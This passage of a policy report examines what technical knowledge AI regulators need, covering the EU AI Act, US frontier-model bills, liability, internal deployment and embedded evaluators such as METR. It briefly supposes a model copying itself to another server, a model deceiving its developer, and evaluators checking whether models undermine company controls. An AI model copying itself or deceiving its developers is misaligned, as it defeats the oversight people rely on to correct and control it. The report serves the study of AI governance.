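That question has no useful answer for a model that can write poems, sort job applications and explain chemistry. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) notes that the Commission wrote its draft before the release of ChatGPT. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) says excitement over ChatGPT led the Council, which represents the member states, to add general-purpose AI. Under the Council's version, a general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk use would have to meet the requirements for that use. Since almost any capable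 chatbot can sort job applications, the requirements for hiring software could have applied to nearly all of them. The European Parliament instead proposed separate duties for what it called foundation models.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to return to the original idea. They wrote in a joint paper that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such," according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). They wanted codes of conduct for the models themselves. France and Germany may have been protecting their own promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but they may also have believed that the danger lay in how people used the models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that even their alternative would have made developers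 publish technical information about their models.

They lost the main argument, and the final Act, published in July 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models. Developers must write technical documentation and publish a summary of each model's training data. If a model poses "systemic risk," the developer must also evaluate it and reduce the risks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This duty can therefore apply regardless of how customers use the model.

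Rules on models have gaps too. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biology model, seems to escape the strictest duties, even though those duties cover the risk that a model will make biological weapons easier to develop. A rule on DNA orders might catch a dangerous user of such a model even when the rules on models do not.

The duties for models took effect before most of the rules for uses. The duties for models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028.

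The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, which saves both it and the regulator much argument. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how companies manage quality. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, concludes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gained time.

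The delay shows that a rule about uses can require a lot of technical work before anyone can apply it. It doesn't prove that uses are harder to regulate than models, because high-risk uses involve many more companies and products, and the EU didn't wait for standards before regulating models. It relied instead on a code of practice, which lets each developer that signs it define its own levels of risk and decide which risks are acceptable. That was quicker, but it left developers with decisions that a well-informed regulator might have made.

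### Which harms people can see where they use AI

A regulator of uses can act only on harms that someone outside the developer notices.

| Harm | Visible where people use the model? | Who would see it | What that person must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased loan decision | Yes, in the lender's records, but rarely in a single decision | A bank examiner | Credit, discrimination law and statistics |
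| Wrong medical advice | Often, if a professional checks it | A doctor, nurse or pharmacist | Medicine |
| Cyberattack by a customer | The attack is visible, but the model's part in it may not be | The victim's security staff, or the developer through its usage records | Computer security and how attackers use models |
| Stolen model weights | No | The developer's security staff, if anyone | Computer security and how the company stores its models |
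| Misbehavior by a model used only inside the developer | Only inside the company | Employees | What the model should have done and how it normally behaves |

Suppose a bank's software approves 800 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 700 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants from another. American law requires the bank to give each rejected applicant specific reasons, but an applicant sees only their own letter, and the reasons in it may look sensible. An examiner with the bank's files could find the difference without inspecting the model, though someone who knows credit would have to decide which applicants were equally qualified. The International Center for Law & Economics observes that explaining each refusal does not directly ensure that similar applicants have similar approval rates. A rule about those rates might therefore work better than one requiring explanations, and regulators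 would need to know less about the model to enforce it.

A pharmacist who reads wrong medical advice before the patient takes the drug can easily spot the error, but a patient who asks a chatbot at home may never learn that the answer was wrong.

A hospital that finds its records locked in a cyberattack may not know whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one. Police can charge the attacker under ordinary law if they find that person in a country that will cooperate. The model developer's records might show the attacker's requests much earlier, but a hospital regulator has no reason to see those records.

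A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The original still works normally, so a hospital or bank using it would not notice the theft. To prevent such a theft, a regulator has to examine the developer's security.

### Models that only the developer uses

The last kind of harm in the table may become the most important if developers use their best models to build the next ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organization that developed it. The paper cites Amodei's report that AI wrote about 90 percent of Anthropic's code. Internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones, and may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Internal deployment is also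 a use of AI, but AI research has no expert agency like those for medicine and aviation, and most of the people who know how AI is used there work for the developers.

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the EU's rules, the state laws of California and New York, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026.

Some rules don't clearly cover internal use. The federal bill would require every covered developer to hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. But its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody, so the government could not use that ban against a company that used its model only internally. The EU Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use," which probably includes most internal models, though nobody has tested this. The state laws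 mention internal use but do not define how much of it counts as "extensive."

The rules also assume that a model stays much the same between assessments. Companies release public products in versions, but they can change an internal model every day. If a developer must report any change that raises a model's score on a hacking test by 5 points or more, it could make 30 changes in a month, each worth 1 point, and raise the score by 30 points without having to report anything. The state laws also require regular summaries, but developers write these themselves and do not have to attach the underlying test data.

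A regulator normally establishes that a company falls within its jurisdiction before demanding information, checking compliance and punishing violations. The remaining gap is that establishing jurisdiction over an internal model requires information the regulator cannot yet demand, namely how much computing power went into the model, what it can do and how the company uses it. With a public model, customers, journalists and rival companies would supply some of this information. Kwon and Casper warn that under the federal bill a company could run a powerful internal model for years without the government finding out, unless an employee spoke up.

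This circular problem is smaller for the best-known developers, because the five lawyers could find their names in a newspaper. Congress could also solve part of it by requiring companies to register if, for example, they spend more than $1 billion a year on computing. An accountant could check that from invoices and company accounts. The commission would then know which companies to ask, but still not what to ask for. Kwon and Casper make the same point about New York, where large developers must register but do not have to list their internal models.

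Congress could then require a list of every internal model above a certain size. The developer might leave one out or call it an experiment. Invoices would show how much the company spent on computing in total, but not which model used it. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as important work the company relies on, or on the total computing power it has used. The first test fits the danger better, but the regulator would have to rely on the developer's description. The second is easier to check but might miss a small, dangerous model and catch a large, harmless one. They also suggest that companies keep records of every change for inspectors, who would need enough expertise to understand them.

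A rule that applies only to released models gives a developer a reason to keep its strongest model in-house, where it can still profit by using the model to develop products faster than its rivals. Competition also discourages the developer from protecting the model well, since strict security costs money and slows the work. The most valuable model might therefore be vulnerable to theft and least covered by the law.

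### Liability

Sacks and Dickinson favor liability law, under which a patient harmed by bad advice could sue the hospital or the developer. The threat of a lawsuit would give both a reason to be careful. a16z also wants existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection to apply when people use AI.

Judges and jurors without technical training regularly decide technical disputes. In an American civil case, each side can hire experts, who write reports and answer the other side's questions under oath. The federal rules of evidence require a judge to exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable. The judge can assess a method without repeating the expert's work, by asking whether anyone has tested it, how often it goes wrong and whether other specialists accept it. Judges can also appoint experts, though they rarely do. In 1996 a federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about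 silicone breast implants appointed four scientists, who reported two years later that they had found no good evidence that the implants caused the connective-tissue diseases at issue.

The five lawyers could borrow these methods, which work best when someone can afford to oppose the company. They would work less well if nearly everyone who understood frontier models worked for a developer or hoped to. a16z accepts that prosecutors and judges may need outside technical help with violations involving AI.

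A court can order a developer to produce its test results and internal messages, which might reveal far more than a voluntary report. But a plaintiff usually has to make a plausible claim before getting these documents, and someone who suspects a hidden defect may need them to make that claim. This is a milder version of the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. If an internal model misbehaves without injuring anyone, nobody outside the company can sue.

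Liability is also weak because it can be hard to prove what caused an injury, as *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges. A hospital suing a developer over a criminal's attack would have to show that the developer's model made a difference, and the developer could reply that the criminal would have succeeded with a free model.

Even if victims were certain to win in court, liability would not give developers enough reason to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, an average of $2 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would remove the risk. Society would be better off with the safeguard, but a developer worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so its average loss is only $500 million and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Congress could require insurance, but the insurer would then need to know how dangerous the model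 was.

Developers can also try to weaken liability law before anyone is hurt. The White House asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models illegally. Depending on the wording, that could prevent a hospital from suing a developer under state law even if the developer had ignored clear warnings about the attacker. a16z wants judges to consider whether a defendant followed the best practices for companies of its kind and size. That is reasonable if the practices are good, but if developers write them, they could set a low standard and cite it in their defense.

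## What current proposals require the regulator to know

In June 2026, about three months after the White House asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator, federal officials in effect forced a frontier model off the market. There are several competing schemes for making such decisions in the United States, and the European Union has one in force. Some require the regulator only to confirm that it has received a document, while others require it to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh the risk of catastrophe.

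### The June order and Fable 5

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), it gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can attack computer systems. The same agencies decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model." Whether a model is reviewed therefore depends on a technical test that the five lawyers on the imaginary commission could not design.

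Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to plan for the government to have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The arrangement is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any authority to require a license or approval. On paper, a developer can therefore release its model without waiting for the access period to end.

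The process may not be voluntary in practice. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported doubts about whether it was. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) went further in August, writing in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." A company may hesitate to refuse a request from a government that can hurt it in other ways.

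On June 12 the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public altogether. Lawyers could write such a rule, and anyone with an account could see whether the company had obeyed it. But the reason for the rule was a security vulnerability, and settling the disagreement over how serious it was required someone who understood the model.

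Hiring experts does not guarantee that decision-makers will listen to them first. The government had experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* repeats Politico's list of the seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. The list included the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce, but nobody who worked at CAISI. CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access.

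CAISI has since lost some of its independence. In June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told it to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government put the order into effect. Its director left in July. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers. In November it still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it influence and money.

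### Laws already passed

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can sue those that don't, but no official reviews a model under the law before release. Bullock writes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a framework that covers its safety practices only briefly and in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand the detail other developers provide.

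New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but puts its office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's examiners know how to go through a company's records and question its managers, but they have much less reason to know how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The department can write some rules of its own, so it might require more than California does. Bullock doubts, however, that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies very closely. Illinois has also passed a law, which adds outside audits but gives no agency explicit power to define a good audit.

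The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if a model crosses 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU courts can review the Office's decisions. Developers don't need the Office's approval to release a model, so it may not learn of a danger until customers have the model.

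### The bills in Congress

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June 2026. It would turn CAISI into a regulator, allow it $100 million a year and let it license private auditors. Bullock called it the best federal framework so far, but opposed it as written because it would block state laws "specifically regulating" how companies develop AI for three years. He also noticed that CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring what the auditor found.

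In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its duties grow with the size of the developer. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed independent verification organization, a private body that would judge whether its safety measures are good enough. The regulator would mostly need accounting skills to work out which of these duties apply to a developer.

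An accountant could not apply the standard those organizations would use, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $5 billion of benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. Two competent experts could easily disagree by that much about something that has never happened, and the developer would have a strong incentive to favor the lower estimate.

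The bill also creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, this official could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, the model could fall outside the law, and the official could not extend the law to cover it.

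In an emergency, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that this requires an "imminent catastrophic risk," which the bill ties to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which would probably rule out another order like the one against Fable 5 if it concerned this kind of danger.

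Neither text is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counts eleven AI bills that had left committee by September 17, none of which had reached the House floor. The House Science Committee's version (2026) of another bill, H.R. 9363, would require the Commerce Department to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days. Establishing the center by law would make it harder for a president to close it or let it decline.

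### What developers and ARI propose

OpenAI's own blueprint, published in June, would require CAISI to evaluate a frontier model before release but would not let it block the model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews the blueprint provision by provision and finds that much of it depends on measurements nobody has yet agreed on, such as how to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. CAISI would develop that measurement with the companies it was measuring. This might be the fastest way to get a good measurement, because developers know the most, but it would also let them help choose the test they have to pass.

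OpenAI would also replace state laws with the federal system. Khan warns that if Congress cancels the state laws first, there may be a period in which neither system works. The FRONTIER Act could have the same problem because it gives developers up to a year to publish their frameworks. If its limits on state laws took effect immediately, California's requirements could lapse well before the federal ones began. A developer that wanted weak rules could get them temporarily by having Congress act in that order.

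Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a framework along with an essay by Amodei. Khan likens the framework's testing system to the Federal Aviation Administration's, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. In November Amodei also called for power to block risky training and for the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The five lawyers could count the days, but they would need information from inside the company to know when a model had become "much stronger" and whether engineers had started using it early.

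ARI wants the government to write the safety standards and examine every covered developer itself, at least until a market of good private verifiers exists. It separates the question of whether a developer follows its own framework from the question of whether that framework is good enough, which other proposals often combine. Accredited private bodies could eventually help with the first, but the government would always answer the second. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

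| Scheme | What triggers review | Who decides | Main source of information | If the regulator is late | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Classified test of hacking ability | White House and security agencies | Government tests | On paper, the developer may release | The president |
| FRONTIER Act (emergency orders) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Developer's reports and a licensed verifier | The model stays in use | Federal courts |
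| OpenAI's blueprint | A planned release | The developer | CAISI's tests | The developer may release | Nobody needs to, because CAISI cannot block |
| ARI's blueprint | Scheduled examinations, incidents and tips from employees | A federal regulator | Government examiners and developers' filings | An emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court | A court |
| California SB 53 | No review before release | The developer | Developer's own documents | There is no deadline to miss | State courts, if the attorney general sues |
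| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | EU AI Office | Developer's documents and the Office's tests | The model stays on the market | EU courts |

### When the regulator is late

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer may release the model if CAISI misses its deadline. This protects developers from an agency that is slow, underfunded or hostile. But as Khan observes, it also means the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up.

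If developers submit 20 models a year and each review takes six people eight weeks, the reviews take 20 × 6 × 8 = 960 person-weeks. If each evaluator works 46 weeks a year, the agency needs 960 ÷ 46, or about 21 full-time evaluators. With only 12, it can finish 11 reviews, and the other nine models go on sale without the review the law requires.

Even 21 evaluators would not always be enough, because they can staff only three reviews at once. If five developers finished models in the same week, two of those models would wait eight weeks for a team. A developer worried about its results could submit its model when the agency was busiest, or submit several versions together. To finish the same review within the June order's 30 days, the agency would need 12 people instead of six, and some tests can't go faster with more people.

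CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News. If an evaluator costs $300,000 a year including overheads, 21 would cost $6.3 million, leaving $3.7 million for computing and all of CAISI's other work. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $10 million on computing and infrastructure roughly every two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, which would make the British budget about $80 million. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The European Commission planned for more than 140 people when it set up the AI Office in 2024, but many of them work on other things, such as research policy and helping companies adopt AI. The $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft would put CAISI's budget ahead of the British institute's, but the FRONTIER Act's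 official summary mentions no money for its new office.

The default also affects how capable a developer wants the agency to be. If the developer can release its model when the agency misses a deadline, it gains when Congress keeps the agency small. If it must wait for approval, it loses sales every week and has reason to ask Congress for more evaluators. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which doesn't fit the most cynical reading of its blueprint, that the company wants an agency too small to meet its deadlines.

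Waiting for approval would also keep mostly harmless products from customers. With 12 evaluators and 20 models a year, the queue would grow by eight or nine models annually. Even a ten-month wait, the length of time the Interstate Commerce Commission could suspend a rate increase, would use up most of a typical frontier model's commercial life. A short hold that officials could extend for stated reasons might be a reasonable compromise.

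A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power expires after 45 days, before an eight-week review could finish, and a final order requires a written finding. To finish the review in time, the Secretary would have to use more people, start before the emergency or rely on the developer's own tests. ARI would let an order take effect at once and keep it in force while a court considered the government's request for more time. When people dispute whether a safety measure is adequate, ARI would stop development or release until they resolve the dispute, so the developer would bear the burden of uncertainty.

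### Secret criteria and published ones

The White House finished its voluntary AI framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. If developers knew the exact questions in a test of hacking ability, they could train a model to fail it and so look safer than it is. Detailed results might also show attackers which weaknesses to look for. Officials also need enough discretion to respond to dangers the criteria miss, since no list will cover them all. For example, a model might score badly at breaking into computers but be very good at talking employees into giving up their passwords. Discretion also encourages officials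 to develop judgment, because in Gailmard and Patty's model, those who can't use their judgment have little reason to develop any.

Large developers have seen the government's unpublished AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government's preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Keeping it secret can help the largest companies even if nobody intends that. Suppose the reviewers expect a security report that takes two months to write. A company that knows this can write the report while it trains the model, but one that finds out at the end releases its model two months late.

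Secrecy also makes capture hard to detect. An official who approves one model and delays another may have good reasons, or may be helping a friend or punishing a critic. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, outsiders would have to show that policy moved away from the public interest, which they can't do without knowing what the policy is.

The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the standard, including which abilities it worries about, who makes the decision, how long it may take, and how a developer can appeal. It could also give Congress its reasons in private after each decision. The classified part of the June framework covers cyber capabilities, and it is hard to see why a deadline or a list of responsible officials would need to be classified too.

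### What Loper Bright changes

In 1984, in a dispute over emissions involving the oil company Chevron, the Supreme Court sided with the agency and ruled that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court overruled that decision in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about whether herring fishermen had to pay for government-required observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. The majority wrote that agencies "have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities."

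An agency's expertise still matters in disputes about facts. Suppose a model copies itself to another of its developer's servers and an engineer deletes the copy ten minutes later. The FRONTIER Act requires the developer to report a "loss of control" but does not define the phrase. A judge would decide whether this was a loss of control, and could treat the agency's view as useful advice at most. But if the developer denied that the model had copied itself, courts would generally accept the agency's finding if enough evidence supported it.

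Congress can still let an agency fill in details, as the FRONTIER Act does when it tells the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A judge would then check that the rules were reasonable and within the limits Congress set. The Great American AI Act draft is riskier because it doesn't plainly say what happens to developers who ignore their auditors. CAISI might try to punish them under its general rulemaking power, but Bullock thinks courts have become skeptical of such broad readings. Bullock would rather Congress state the consequences explicitly.

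*Loper Bright* weakens an expert agency against a company with good lawyers, but it can also protect the public from a captured agency. In Barbara Smiley's lawsuit over late fees, the Supreme Court deferred to a bank regulator that had sided with the bank. A court facing a similar rule today would have to interpret the statute independently and might rule against the bank. Anthropic's leaked draft bill went further, because it would also have had the court decide questions of fact without deferring to the government.

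### What the five lawyers could enforce

The five lawyers could do much of the work in these schemes. They could check that a developer had registered, published its framework and released a report with each new model. They could also calculate the maximum fine for a late framework by counting the days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation can cost up to $1 million a day, so a developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

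The lawyers could also deal with many disputes about what a developer leaves out of its published reports. Khan points out that under OpenAI's blueprint the developer would write the report and choose what to remove as sensitive. Khan suggests that the developer also file a complete copy confidentially with a regulator. Judges often compare the redacted and complete versions of a document in private to decide whether a company is withholding something it should disclose. The lawyers could recognize an embarrassing email that a developer had called a trade secret, but they would need a biologist to say whether a paragraph about viruses was too dangerous to publish.

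Incident reporting rules are harder for the lawyers to enforce. If a thief copies a model's weights on Monday and the developer reports it three weeks later, the lawyers can use internal messages to prove that it knew earlier, but only once they have heard about the theft. They would also struggle with an incident in which a model deceives its developer, because the FRONTIER Act requires a report only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk." A developer could decide that it didn't, either in good faith or to avoid reporting.

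Employees could tell regulators about some of these cases if the law protected those who did. Employment lawyers already know how to determine whether a company fired someone for speaking up. The Great American AI Act draft would protect people who report a violation of federal law. Bullock also wants to protect people who report a serious danger that breaks no law, as a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would. If Congress protected anyone who reasonably believed the danger was real, the lawyers would not have to decide whether it was. The FRONTIER Act omitted the draft's whistleblower protections.

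Regulators without technical expertise could confirm that an audit happened on time and that the auditor and developer had no financial interest in each other, as the FRONTIER Act requires. They could also check some of the auditor's claims. For example, if a framework commits the developer to testing for biological dangers before every release, they could ask for the test report and compare its date with the release date.

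The lawyers could not tell whether the test was any good, set the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, decide whether a new safeguard works, or make the finding that an emergency order requires. The FRONTIER Act would leave much of that judgment to independent verification organizations, but the lawyers would then have to know which of those organizations to trust.

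## Relying on outside evaluators and resident examiners

The five lawyers on the hypothetical commission could get the technical knowledge they lack by licensing independent verification organizations. Or they could rely on resident examiners, who are outside specialists working inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

### Independent verification organizations

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, described an early version of private verification. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. In their design, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. The independent verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act would do a similar job for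 the largest developers.

A private verifier can pay engineers closer to what developers pay, and can change its tests without waiting for a new regulation. But if the developer chooses and pays the verifier, the verifier has a reason to be lenient. Suppose two verifiers each charge $5 million, and one passes nearly every model while the other fails a third of them. A developer that would lose $200 million from a delayed release will hire the lenient one, and the strict one must relax its standards or lose customers.

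The commission could revoke the lenient verifier's license, but it would have to recognize the leniency first. Customers soon get sick when an inspector passes dirty restaurant kitchens, but a verifier that passes dangerous models might keep a clean record for years because the disasters it should prevent are rare.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had the same problem with pollution audits. It required certain industrial plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year trial that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked on with the state's regulator.

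Researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new auditing system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians revisited some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

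Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, or fine dust, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report, made the largest reductions.

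Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so a lack of skill was not the main problem. However, the trial changed several things at once, and we can't tell from it how much each change mattered. It also depended on a regulator that could punish a plant after receiving an honest report.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, began an assessment at Anthropic in August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

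The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same one. METR was at least free to publish a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

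In October, Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which describes "employee-like access" for a six-person METR team. Its members have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The report on Anthropic's pace came out three weeks later but still followed the earlier, broader redaction terms.

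METR has little financial reason to please Anthropic. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although companies supply access and tokens. METR can also raise money elsewhere, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months.

METR has also criticized Anthropic publicly. Reviewing one of the company's risk reports in May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion," partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

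METR also compared the private and public versions of that second report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The five lawyers could not have made that calculation, but if they had both versions, they could have seen that the public one sounded more certain.

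Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. Kwak would expect cultural capture under these conditions. METR's critical reviews are evidence against the idea that its staff have simply adopted Anthropic's views, but Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic gave METR its access voluntarily and can take it away, is harder to answer.

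### The assessors at OpenAI

After Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations on November 16. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will look for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's controls. METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior.

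Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looks "a lot like" contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The agreements differ in how much the public will learn.

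| Arrangement | Staff and time | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may say about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Any non-public information | Whether its findings depended on them |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people | Information in narrow, preset categories | Whether it thinks they were justified |
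| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | How they affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes the pilot's limits. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to any government.

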